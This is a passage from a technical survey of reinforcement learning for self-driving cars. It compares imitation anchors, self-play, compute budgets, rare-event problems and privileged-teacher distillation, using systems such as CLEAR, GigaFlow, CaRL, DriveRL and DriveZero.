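V* is the best achievable return from the starting state s₀, and πₖ is the policy in episode k. The first sum grows when the critic's values are too low, which calibration limits, and the second grows when they are too high, which pessimism limits. Ignoring constants, the total is at most about K(V* − V^μ) + √K, so the average loss per episode becomes small if the recorded drivers were close to optimal. The proof covers an idealised version of the method with fixed-length episodes and assumes that the value functions have limited complexity. It bounds lost reward, not crashes, and a collision with a small penalty would add little to that loss.

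### Keeping the policy close to human driving

A good start does not stop the policy from drifting away from human behaviour later. Researchers at Waymo therefore kept the imitation loss switched on throughout training. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined behaviour cloning with SAC in a method called BC-SAC, which maximises

J(π) + λ E_D[ log π(a | s) ]

J(π) is the expected return, and the second term favors policies that give a high probability to the action the human took. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but only the reward guides it in situations that no recording covers.

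This division of labour allows a simple reward. It deducts points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, in proportion to how close it gets, and includes nothing about lanes, comfort or traffic rules. The policy has to learn these from the recordings, which covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The policy received vehicle positions, the map and the state of the traffic lights, not camera images.

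The researchers ranked ten-second scenes by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them, and trained on the hardest tenth. A scene counts as a failure if the car hits something or leaves the road. Route progress is the distance the car covers relative to the distance the human driver covered.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
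|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. On ordinary scenes, the imitation method did as well or slightly better and drove further, so some of BC-SAC's caution was just slowness. BC-SAC's reward did not include progress, and Lu and colleagues found that adding a small progress term recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

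The researchers sorted 40 failures of each method and found that the kinds differed too. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's, a replayed vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human had been. A real driver in the other vehicle might have braked. But BC-SAC also crashed 7 times after entering the wrong lane or merging badly, and closed-loop imitation had no such crashes. SAC without imitation swerved and braked abruptly, often using the most extreme steering and acceleration available.

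Adding a reward can also help when the human driver saw more than the policy does. A driver may slow down for a cyclist outside the policy's view, and copying the driver then teaches the policy to slow down for no visible reason. *IGDrivSim* (2024) reproduces this gap by restricting what the learner observes, and reports better safety metrics when an RL term with weight 0.05 is added to an imitation loss with weight 1.

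However, the imitation term needs the original recordings. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) found that when cloning continued without them, the policy's actions became less varied. The critic therefore received less varied experience and became worse at distinguishing promising states from poor ones. Performance dropped sharply, but switching off the cloning prevented the collapse.

Another anchor is a KL penalty, added to the loss, that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the policy learned by imitation. The penalty can apply wherever the policy drives, including places that no recording covers, though the frozen copy may choose poor actions there. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that a robot navigation policy did better without this penalty, probably because the penalty discouraged new responses to obstacle arrangements that were rare in the recordings. *Beyond Imitation* instead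 froze the image encoder and the earlier layers of the decoder, which turns image features into a path, and relied on PPO's clip to keep each update small.

Han and Yilmaz (2022), in *Learning to Drive Using Sparse Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, blended the expert into the action itself. If a rule-based expert proposes steering with mean μ_E and variance σ_E², and the RL policy proposes μ_R and σ_R², the car steers around

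( μ_R σ_E² + μ_E σ_R² ) / ( σ_E² + σ_R² )

so the more certain proposal counts for more. With an expert at 0.2 and variance 0.01, and a beginner at −0.4 and variance 0.09, the result is 0.14, close to the expert. The blended policy completed all four test routes in CARLA, whereas SAC, a KL penalty and a learned correction to the expert each completed about 4% to 12% of a route after the same training. But the expert also completed all four routes on its own, and it remained part of the system after training. The result says more about the value of a competent co-driver than about which anchor teaches best.

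NVIDIA's 2026 guide to training its Alpamayo driving models ties the model to recorded driving much more loosely. A model with 10 billion parameters first learns in open loop and then trains by RL in reconstructed streets. The example reward gives 1 per unit of progress and deducts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road, and only 0.01 per unit of distance from the recorded path. The default algorithm, GRPO, needs no critic, so it avoids the critic's cold start.

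### CLEAR: learning corrections to a pretrained plan

The 2026 system CLEAR, whose training cycle the first section described, restrains RL through the form of the action: the policy can only correct a pretrained plan. Shi and colleagues read off the planned path's sideways position ŷᵢ at the four correction points, and estimate a target speed v̂ from the spacing of the predicted waypoints. The small added network receives these five numbers together with the large network's internal features, and proposes the corrections Δyᵢ and Δv. The car then follows

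yᵢ = clip( ŷᵢ + Δyᵢ ), for i = 1 to 4

v = clip( v̂ + Δv )

where clip holds each result within fixed limits. These limits apply to the corrected plan and not to the correction, so they keep the command physically reasonable but do not force it to stay near the imitated one. What mainly preserves the imitated skill is that RL cannot alter the network that produces ŷᵢ and v̂. Even a bad series of updates leaves that network intact underneath.

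On longest6 v2, RL raised route success from 0% to 25% and the driving score from 18.43 to 39.89. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions. RL also raised the score of an older version of the base network, from 13.11 to 37.44, so the gain does not depend on one particular starting network.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the form of the action mattered by replacing the corrections with a new output layer that controlled steering, throttle and brake directly. That version scored 33.91 and completed 19% of routes. It still beat imitation by a wide margin, which suggests that most of the gain came from closed-loop practice and a smaller part from the corrections.

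The shorter runs are a warning:

| Training steps | Steps per round | Mini-batch | Driving score | Route success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | – | 18.43 | 0% |
| 10 million | 1,024 | 256 | 12.72 | 0% |
| 40 million | 4,096 | 1,024 | 25.31 | 14% |
| 100 million | 16,384 | 4,096 | 39.89 | 25% |

After 10 million steps, the policy drove worse than before RL began. The critic may not yet have learned to guide a good policy, but the experiment cannot confirm this because the researchers changed the run length and batch size together. They attribute the failure to the small mini-batch. The 10-million-step run had about 9,800 rounds of updates, compared with about 6,100 in the 100-million-step run, so a lack of updates was not the cause.

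Freezing the base network did not preserve every skill learned by imitation. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one hazard each, CLEAR had a route success rate of 68.2%, compared with 67.3% for SimLingo, the imitation model whose design it follows, with the same base network. This small average gain hides losses in skills that matter for safety. Success fell from 83% to 68% on routes that test traffic signs and from 88% to 83% on emergency braking, while it rose from 53% to 69% at giving way and from 57% to 66% at overtaking.

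### Closed-loop practice without RL

If most of CLEAR's gain came from practising in closed loop, supervised training in closed loop should also help. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lao Siji* using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep a lane and follow a car but cannot turn at junctions. They froze its image encoder and trained about 5% of the parameters. The policy drove through reconstructed streets and, as in DAgger, a teacher corrected it from wherever it had strayed. The teacher had access to the map and supplied a path back to the correct line.

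The researchers scored each of 433 test scenes between 0 and 1, with 0 for an at-fault collision or for leaving the road or the route. The original system averaged 0.377, and training on human recordings raised this to 0.766. Five rounds of closed-loop practice then raised it to about 0.91. Removing the self-correction examples from the last training run lowered the score by 0.117, which is most of what the closed-loop rounds had added.

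The first two rounds of practice produced most of the gain. The last three together added only 0.027, and the fifth made no measurable difference. Longer training on human recordings did not raise the score either. It kept the car closer to the recorded human paths than any comparable version did, but it added more at-fault failures than any other variation on the use of human recordings. Directly copying the human recordings from the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Gao and colleagues explain that once the car is somewhere the human never was, the recording describes a different position and a different moment in the traffic.

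Collisions with vehicles ahead stayed at about 15 scenes after closed-loop training, while failures from leaving the road or the route fell from 56 to 16. When the researchers removed a hand-written rule that limits speed behind another vehicle, front collisions rose to 76. The teacher's feedback never included slowing down, so these results show that extra practice improves only what the feedback covers, not that braking is impossible to learn in closed loop. Several of the comparisons use a single training run, and the team also used the test scenes to choose its training recipe.

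### How much human driving is necessary?

Some researchers reject the warm start. A policy that begins with random weights does not inherit human mistakes, and it practises recoveries that careful drivers never need. There is good evidence that this can work, since the RL policy of Jaeger and colleagues slightly outscored the best imitation policy on longest6 v2 without copying anyone. Self-play has produced still stronger results, but copies of one policy can develop shared habits that no human has.

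Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data it takes to correct this. Their reward is 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, with no term to discourage speeding or forcing through narrow gaps. GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, used nine separately tuned reward terms to discourage such habits.

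The researchers first trained an imitation policy τ on 200 recordings of nine seconds each, 30 minutes in all, and froze it. Then they trained a new policy π from random weights by self-play with PPO, adding the penalty

λ E_π[ KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o) ) ], with λ = 0.075

to the loss. The average runs over situations that π itself reaches. This is not a warm start, since π inherits no weights. Human data only pulls its choices towards human ones while it learns. The imitation policy was a poor driver that reached its destination safely in just 37% of scenes, but the policy trained with its help managed 97%.

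The next table shows results in 10,000 unseen scenes in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements. SMART is an imitation model trained on the full Waymo data set. Success means reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Policy | Human driving copied | Success | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
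| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often and overall success did not change. This trade is still worthwhile if collisions with people are the greater danger. Self-play without human data was far better than SMART at completing its task, though slightly more likely to hit someone.

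The remaining collisions were also milder. With the anchor, the largest change in speed at impact was 7.4 metres per second, compared with 14.8 without it, and the share of collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%. These shares may be unreliable, because the average impact reported for self-play alone is too low to match them.

The benefit for predictability is clearer. Self-play alone finished a scene in 38 steps on average, while the anchored policy took 64. Anchoring also reduced the distance along the road between the car and the human driver's position at the same moment, from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. The anchored policy kept larger gaps and yielded at junctions. Pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate such a car more easily. However, resembling a human driver is not enough to make a policy safe. SMART scored highest on a standard measure of realism, at 0.755 against 0.725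 for the anchored policy and 0.680 for self-play alone, but it had more at-fault collisions than the anchored policy.

In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the advantage over imitation in at-fault collisions disappeared. The policy with 30 minutes of human data caused a collision in 2.6% of runs, compared with 2.7% for SMART and 4.9% for self-play alone. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that their short training scenes contain too few difficult encounters. All the policies received exact positions instead of camera images, and no real person had to react to them.

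The "thirty minutes" figure excludes other human data. The simulator took its roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, equivalent to 125 hours of traffic. With only ten such scenes, the anchored policy's at-fault collision rate was 14%. These records are easier to collect than demonstrations because nobody has to drive well in them, but they still have to come from real streets. Copying a small amount of human driving did not reduce the practice needed either, since self-play ran for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with or without the anchor.

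## How much driving and computing the training takes

The self-play runs of Cornelisse and colleagues each took 20 billion environment steps, which is no longer exceptional. The table compares five RL runs for urban driving. Roach's 10 million steps were a normal budget in 2021 but are a small one today. GigaFlow, the self-play system from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), was trained on more driving than any other system here. DriveRL is the privileged teacher for the camera-based planner in *DriveZero*.

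| System | Input | Steps | Simulated driving | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach (2021, historical), Zhang and colleagues | Bird's-eye drawing of exact positions | 10 million | 12 days | 1 GPU machine, 6 simulators | Under a week |
| CaRL (2025), Jaeger and colleagues | Bird's-eye drawing of exact positions | 300 million | 347 days | 8 A100 GPUs, 128 simulators | 1 week |
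| GigaFlow (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Positions of road users and map points | 1 trillion | 9,500 years | 8 A100 GPUs | Under 10 days |
| CLEAR (2026), Shi and colleagues | Camera image | 100 million | 116 days | 8 H100 GPUs, plus 32 V100 GPUs for 64 simulators | About 6 days |
| DriveRL (2026), *DriveZero* | Exact positions and map | 52 billion | 329 years | 96 GPUs | 21 hours |

The driving times for CaRL and CLEAR assume ten steps a second, the rate at which Roach trained. GigaFlow's total adds up the experience of every road user in the simulation, so one minute with 100 vehicles counts as 100 minutes.

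GigaFlow trains for 10,000 times as many steps as CLEAR, but the total computing differs much less. CaRL used about 1,300 GPU-hours, GigaFlow and DriveRL about 2,000 each, and CLEAR about 5,800, though many of CLEAR's were on older GPUs. The computing needed per step therefore matters as much as the number of steps.

### Noisy estimates and discarded data

PPO uses a sample of recent driving to estimate which change would improve the policy. The estimate is noisy because the same manoeuvre can turn out well or badly, depending on the traffic. Suppose that creeping forward at a junction earns 1 point more than waiting, on average, but that returns vary between drives with a standard deviation of 20 points. The policy has to try each option about 3,200 times before the difference equals two standard errors. Halving the noise in the estimate takes four times as much driving. A good critic reduces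 the noise by subtracting the predictable part of the return.

Successive steps also add less information than their number suggests, because each covers a tenth of a second of driving and looks much like the one before. CaRL collects 65,536 steps per round, but they come from 128 simulators that each drive for 51 seconds.

Because PPO is on-policy, CaRL discards each round of data after three passes, with four network updates per pass. Its 300 million steps therefore yield only about 55,000 updates. More passes would get more out of each step, but after the first update the data no longer come from the current policy, and the estimates become biased.

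Roach could reuse its driving data many times only because its learning rate was very low. In each round of training, it made 20 passes over the data and adjusted the network 960 times. When Jaeger and colleagues raised the learning rate 25-fold, to the value common for PPO on Atari video games, but kept the 20 passes, Roach's driving score on longest6 v2 fell from 22 to 2. With the full set of Atari settings, including only four passes, the score rose to 33 and training took 22 hours instead of 32.

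### The curse of rarity

Another difficulty is that the events that matter most for safety are so rare that few updates carry any information about them, which Liu and Feng call the *curse of rarity*. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. At 20 km/h and ten steps a second, a policy that matched the national rate would drive about 1.4 billion steps between crashes. A run as long as CaRL's would probably contain no crashes at that rate, and about seven at the San Francisco rate.

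Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million steps. A mini-batch of 16,384 steps has less than a 2% chance of including it, and even then it is only one of the 16,384 steps being averaged. Measuring how often the situation arises, to within about 10%, takes roughly 100 occurrences, or 100 million steps, which is as many as CLEAR uses in its entire training.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues met a related problem in GigaFlow. As the policy improved, ordinary driving, such as going straight between junctions, came to dominate the data. The critic predicted the results of this driving so well that the advantages were close to zero, and the policy learned almost nothing from it. The researchers therefore dropped up to 80% of the samples, those with the smallest advantages, before each update. This reduces computation and gives unusual events more weight, but it can't add dangerous situations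 that never arose.

Another remedy is to add dangerous events to the simulation. Recorded traffic seldom includes a car that brakes suddenly, so the DriveRL simulator selects 3% of the vehicles in the lane ahead as candidates. Each candidate has a 5% chance per step of braking to a halt at up to 10 m/s², so nearly all of them brake within the 22-second episode. The right frequency is a matter of judgement, and adding such events may not improve benchmark scores. In a self-play version of DriveRL, adding these braking events and two other disturbances lowered the average nuPlan score from 93.1 to 92.3.

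### Why a flat reward curve proves little

Researchers often stop training when the average return stops rising. Suppose one episode in 10,000 ends in a crash that lowers the return by 60 points. Eliminating that crash would raise the average return by only 0.006 points. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, a curve that averages 1,000 episodes at a time fluctuates by about 0.6 points, roughly 100 times that gain. The curve therefore looks flat whether these crashes are becoming rarer, staying as frequent or becoming more frequent.

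Targeted tests can reveal what the average hides. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly tested GigaFlow on a road where an obstacle forced several lanes of traffic into one:

| Training steps | Behaviour at the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Cars avoid collisions but cannot merge across several lanes |
| 10 billion | Cars in the left lane sometimes merge |
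| 100 billion | All cars merge reliably |

In another test, three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, and the policy became reliable only after a trillion steps. At 10 billion steps it already handled much ordinary driving, so either failure would have been hard to detect from an average score.

A training curve also measures a policy's performance only in the traffic it trains in. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps. It then tested them among copies of a self-play policy and among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple car-following rule. More training did not close the gap in at-fault collisions between the two kinds of traffic.

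### Repeated runs

Each total in the first table describes one run, but a research project needs many. Two runs with the same settings can end with very different scores because they start from different random weights and meet different traffic. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach five times, its scores averaged 22, with a standard deviation of 14. Detecting a 5-point improvement at two standard errors would then take about 60 runs of each version, or about 2,000 A100 hours per version at 32 hours a run.

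Jaeger and colleagues used five training runs for most comparisons and three for their final system. Those three runs took one week each on eight GPUs, or three weeks in total. They also note that slow simulators and long runs rule out an automatic search for good settings, so researchers have to rely on settings from other problems and a limited number of trials.

### CaRL: a simple reward that benefits from scale

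The easiest way to collect more driving is to run more simulators at once, which also calls for larger mini-batches. Training with the additive reward discussed earlier failed with these larger mini-batches, while results with CaRL's simpler reward improved. The next table shows the changes from that result to CaRL's final version. Each row keeps the changes above it, and all rows except the last use 10 million steps.

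| Change | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reward, mini-batch of 256 | 21 | – |
| Mini-batch of 1,024 | 38 | 85% |
| Three passes over the data instead of four | 40 | 84% |
| Normalisation layers in the network | 42 | 93% |
| Extra information for the critic | 41 | 94% |
| Wider view, planned route shown only at junctions | 31 | 63% |
| 300 million steps, mini-batch of 16,384 | 64 | 82% |

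By far the largest gain came in the last row, where both the amount of driving and the mini-batch size changed, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

The previous row shows that short training runs can be misleading when choosing a design. Roach could see only 30 metres ahead, too little to react to fast traffic, and CaRL extended this to 78 metres. In a short run of 10 million steps, the change lowered the score by 10 points, mainly because the policy took wrong turns, although it hit fewer vehicles. In long runs, however, Jaeger and colleagues found the extended view important for scores above 50.

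### GigaFlow: a trillion steps of self-play

GigaFlow reduced the computing needed for each step by replacing the game engine with a much simpler world that runs on GPUs. It simulates 38,400 copies of this world at once, each with up to 150 road users, on distorted versions of eight maps. One network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, so the program can compute all their actions together. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that self-play also creates a curriculum without manual design, because the other road users improve along with the policy.

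Each road user receives its own random reward weights, because identical drivers would give the policy poor practice. The weights set how much red lights, comfort or staying in the lane count in that road user's reward. The network sees the weights of the road user it controls but not those of the others. Some road users drive cautiously and a few drive against the traffic, and the policy has to cope with all of them.

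GigaFlow processed about 1.2 million steps a second, for under $5 per million kilometres. The full 1.6 billion km of training would therefore cost less than $8,000. The finished policy outscored specialised systems on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, without training on any of the three. In GigaFlow's own traffic, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but this is not comparable with a human crash rate because the policy was driving among copies of itself.

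Scale alone probably does not explain GigaFlow's results. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits the varied reward weights with helping GigaFlow cope with unfamiliar traffic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) worked towards reproducing GigaFlow with PufferDrive, an open-source library, but its policies did not perform as well as the original's. Because the training process was changed in major ways, this does not refute the original results, but it suggests that the training method is hard to transfer.

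GigaFlow's trillion training steps may not be necessary. With 1 billion steps, a version of CaRL scored 93.1 out of 100 on nuPlan's Val14 test in reactive traffic, compared with 93.8 for GigaFlow. Jaeger and colleagues estimate that the two needed similar computing overall, because each GigaFlow step takes much less. The comparison slightly favours CaRL because it trained on nuPlan itself.

### DriveRL: 329 years in 21 hours

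DriveRL also trains from random weights, but in traffic taken from real recordings. Each episode starts from one of 922,703 nuPlan scenes and lasts up to 110 steps, at five steps a second. In half the simulated worlds, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the rest they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The recordings also supply the destinations, points the human driver later reached, but the policy does not learn by copying the driver's actions.

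The reward resembles CaRL's in that it multiplies measures of good driving:

rₜ = hₜ + (1 − dₜ)( gₜ + (1/110) × Πqₜ )

Here hₜ is the penalty for a collision (−1) or for leaving the road (−2 or more, depending on speed), and dₜ is 1 if such an event ends the episode and 0 otherwise. The term gₜ is a one-time bonus of 0.5 for reaching the destination. The product Πqₜ combines six scores between 0 and 1, for lane keeping, distance from the lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speed. A perfect episode earns 1 point for driving well and 0.5 for arriving.

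The size of the run follows from the training settings:

- Each GPU simulates 2,048 worlds, so 96 GPUs simulate 196,608.
- One round of 110 steps in every world produces 21.6 million steps.
- After each round, PPO makes four passes over the data, with 11 adjustments per pass.
- 2,400 rounds produce 51.9 billion steps, or 329 years of driving at five steps a second.

This total is an upper limit, because a serious error can end an episode early. The run took about 21 hours, at almost 700,000 steps a second.

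The next table compares DriveRL with a replay of the human driver's path on three sets of nuPlan scenes. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine progress, safety, comfort and compliance with some traffic rules.

| Test set | Human path, replayed traffic | DriveRL, replayed traffic | Human path, reactive traffic | DriveRL, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 80.3 | 94.3 |
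| Test14-random | 94.0 | 94.5 | 75.9 | 95.0 |
| Test14-hard | 86.0 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 89.2 |

The comparison is fairer in replayed traffic, because the fixed human path still fits it. DriveRL leads there too, though by only half a point on the random scenes. Its average over all six tests is 93.0, which rises to 93.6 when the policy compares 64 possible actions before each move by simulating each one five steps ahead.

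These scores are weak evidence about rare failures, because the 1,118 scenes of Val14 add up to less than five hours of driving. GigaFlow had 15 collisions in them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed all 15 to faulty starting positions, sensor noise, pedestrians who did not react or other road users who ran red lights, which means that much of the remaining error at this level comes from the benchmark.

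The nuPlan score also leaves out red-light violations, as did DriveRL's reward, so the policy could train for 329 simulated years without being penalised for them. In a separate, smaller experiment, *DriveZero* added a red-light term to the reward. The violation rate, counted only in scenes where the human driver had complied, fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, so choosing a policy by these scores would have favoured the one that ran more red lights.

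### Why learning from camera images is so much slower

CLEAR trained for 100 million steps in about six days, or roughly 190 steps a second. DriveRL ran about 3,600 times as fast on 2.4 times as many GPUs. At CLEAR's speed, DriveRL's training would have taken more than eight years.

Much of the extra computation comes from the images. At each step, CARLA has to render a camera view, and a network with about 800 million parameters has to process it. DriveRL renders no images, and its network of 5.7 million parameters takes as input a list of at most 96 road users and 256 pieces of map.

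Rendering also uses GPU memory that the neural network needs. One CARLA simulator uses about 6 GB, and CARLA crashed often during training. Shi and colleagues therefore moved the simulators to 32 older GPUs, two on each, and connected them over a network to the eight newer GPUs that ran the policy. Even so, each simulator ran at only about three steps a second. The team also froze the large neural network during RL because computing was limited.

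CARLA's simulation also contributes to the speed gap, along with rendering and network size. CaRL ran CARLA without rendering images and used a network of only 2 million parameters, but training still ran at only about 500 steps a second. CARLA is slow because it simulates detailed physics and traffic in separate programs, whereas DriveRL updates thousands of simple worlds in one GPU operation.

With a faster simulator, the network would become the bottleneck. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* used simplified images that are quick to produce, but still found that direct RL with a full-size driving network took too much computing, because every step requires running the network and every update requires computing changes throughout it. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that a vision-based policy that needs as much data as GigaFlow might take as much computing as pretraining a large language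 model.

### The same driving on real roads

On a road, this driving could only happen in real time. The next table shows what the recent runs would require from 100 cars driving day and night. The distances assume an average speed of 20 km/h, except for GigaFlow's, which is known, and the crash estimates use the two human crash rates given above.

| Run | Distance | Time with 100 cars | Crashes at the US rate | Crashes at the San Francisco rate |
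|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 56,000 km | 1 day | 0.1 | 2 |
| CaRL | 170,000 km | 3.5 days | 0.2 | 7 |
| DriveRL | 58 million km | 3.3 years | 72 | 2,300 |
| GigaFlow | 1.6 billion km | 95 years | 2,000 | 65,000 |

Even the shorter runs, which look feasible for a large company, would put an untrained policy on the road. The crash counts are based on the assumption that the cars drive as safely as people from the first day, but a policy that starts from random weights crashes within seconds. GigaFlow's cars were still leaving their lanes and crashing after 100 million steps, which is almost a year of driving. A fleet of 100 cars would drive this badly for its first three and a half days on the road.

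## Training in cheaper worlds and transferring the result

Developers can avoid most of this burden by training the policy in a world that takes fewer resources to use than a street or a game engine, then transferring what it has learned. That world may be a list of exact positions, a neural network that predicts what happens next, or a copy of a real street rebuilt from recordings. Crashes during training then happen only in simulation. But every such world leaves something out, and the policy cannot learn to handle what is missing.

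### Privileged teachers

RL from camera images takes a lot of computation, so a privileged teacher first learns to drive from exact positions. A camera-based student then learns from the teacher by supervised training, which provides a complete target for every image instead of a single reward.

Zhang and colleagues used this method in 2021 with Roach. Once the teacher had finished its RL training, the student trained as follows:

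1. The student copies recordings of the teacher's driving.
2. The student drives in CARLA, using one wide-angle camera image and the car's speed.
3. For every situation the student reaches, the teacher receives the exact scene and computes what it would have done.
4. The student trains on these answers and drives again, for five rounds in all.

This is DAgger with a program as the expert. People are poorly suited to that role because they find it hard to say what steering angle they would choose while someone else is driving.

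A student can also learn from more than a neural network's final action. Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of training target by testing the student in a town and weather it had not seen in training. They counted a drive as successful if the car finished the route without colliding or getting stuck.

| What the student copied | Success | Vehicle collisions per km | Red lights run per km |
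|---|---|---|---|
| Actions of a rule-based autopilot | 31% | 0.63 | 3.33 |
| Roach's actions | 57% | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| Roach's action probabilities | 74% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Roach's action probabilities and internal features | 87% | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| (Roach itself) | 95% | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The teacher's action probabilities help the student because they show whether hard braking was the only sensible choice or one of several. The student trained on the autopilot did badly partly because it stopped for reflections in puddles. Even the best student hit other vehicles about six times as often as its teacher and ran nearly four times as many red lights.

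Training the student to copy Roach's internal features initially made it drive worse. Those features include the planned route, which cannot be inferred from the student's original input of an image and a speed. Copying the features worked only after the researchers added the navigation command to that input.

Some missing facts cannot be supplied this way. Suppose a parked van hides the kerb, and in 5% of such scenes a pedestrian is about to step out. The teacher knows when a pedestrian is there, so it stops in those scenes and passes at 40 km/h in the rest. The student sees the same van every time. If training minimises squared error, the student's best answer is the average speed, 38 km/h. If it minimises absolute error, the best answer is 40 km/h. A careful driver would slow down in case a pedestrian was there, but the teacher always knows and never needs to, so more training data would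 not teach the student to do it.

### Gigapixel: practice in a world of boxes

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (June 2026) applies the same idea to self-play. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws the simplified box images described earlier at 50,000 agent steps a second on one GPU, counting each vehicle's step separately. This is about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM's photorealistic renderer.

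1. **Train the teacher.** A network with 2.7 million parameters learns by self-play from exact positions for 25 billion agent steps, with random reward weights as in GigaFlow.
2. **Let the student drive.** The student receives box images and controls every vehicle in the scene. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements.
3. **Label its situations.** The program copies the simulation at the current moment and lets the teacher drive on in the copy. The path that vehicle i takes there becomes the target τᵢ.
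4. **Update the student.** Training moves the student's planned path towards the target. The student practises for 150 million steps.
5. **Adapt it to real images.** The layers that process images learn to handle camera photographs, while the planning layers stay frozen.

Steps 2 to 4 minimise the DAgger objective

E_{S ~ d(π)} E_i [ L( π(oᵢ), τᵢ ) ]

where S is the scene, oᵢ is the image that vehicle i receives and L measures the difference between two paths. The important part is d(π), the distribution of scenes that arises when the student π drives all the vehicles. As in any use of DAgger, these scenes include the student's own mistakes.

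With a small image network, this method reached a driving score of 60 out of 100 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than self-play RL from the same images. The comparison excludes the teacher's 25 billion steps, but those take little compute because the teacher is small and needs no images.

Step 5 uses pairs of images that show the same moment, one from a real camera and the other drawn by Gigapixel from the recorded positions. The image layers learn to produce the same features and the same plan from the photograph as from the drawing:

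L( π_real, π_sim ) + λ ‖E_real − E_sim‖²

E stands for the features that the image layers pass to the planning layers, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The next table shows how much each choice affected the HUGSIM driving score, which has a maximum of 100.

| Version | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 33.2 |
| Student controls only one vehicle during practice | 30.1 |
| Behaviour cloning in place of practice | 18.6 |
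| No matching of features | 18.5 |
| No matching of features, planning layers not frozen | 15.8 |

Most of the benefit of practice came from letting the student act at all, and self-play added 3 points. Removing feature matching, which supported transfer, hurt the student's performance as much as removing practice.

This world is limited because it contains only boxes, lanes and traffic lights, with no debris, rain or low sun. The adaptation step can make this worse. If the recorded positions omit a piece of debris, the photograph shows it but the drawing shows an empty road, so training teaches the image layers to treat the debris as empty road.

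### DriveZero: a planner that never enters a simulator

*DriveZero* (September 2026) trains its student, a camera planner, on about 100,000 recorded scenes instead of having it practice. Each scene contains both the camera images and the exact positions of everything around the car.

1. The trained teacher, DriveRL, receives the exact positions and a goal. It drives on for four seconds in simulation, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements.
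2. The student receives the images from four cameras, the car's own motion and a navigation command, and proposes 64 paths.
3. Training moves only the proposal closest to the teacher's path towards it, so different proposals can specialise in different manoeuvres.
4. A second part of the network learns to predict how each proposal would score for collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision, comfort and direction of travel. On the road, the car follows the proposal with the highest predicted score.

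No training step requires a rendered image. The student trains on about 2.5 million examples in 25 passes, compared with CLEAR's 100 million rendered steps. Some of the computation shifts to the image encoder, which first trains on about 1.6 billion images, counting repeats. That training needs no simulator or human labels, since the encoder learns to reproduce the features of existing vision networks.

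The researchers tested whether the RL teacher gives better targets than a human driver. All three versions in the table use the same small encoder, and the scores come from the standard NAVSIM test.

| Target paths | Overall score | Collision avoidance | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 93.92 | 98.76 | 91.99 |
| DriveRL | 93.61 | 98.60 | 91.64 |
| DriveRL with additional goals | 94.41 | 99.17 | 91.79 |

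With one path per scene, the teacher was slightly worse than the human. It did better only when it also drove other manoeuvres from the same starting point. If the human driver turned left, the recording cannot show how that person would have gone straight on, but the teacher can drive both. RL's advantage here comes from this wider range of manoeuvres and is half a point.

A larger version, trained on 237,000 additional simulated scenes, scored 95.3 on the same test, and the human driver scored 94.8. The human lost points almost entirely for covering less distance, scoring 87.5 for progress against the planner's 92.5. The planner drove slightly less safely, scoring 99.2 for collision avoidance and 99.4 for staying on the road, while the human scored 100 on both.

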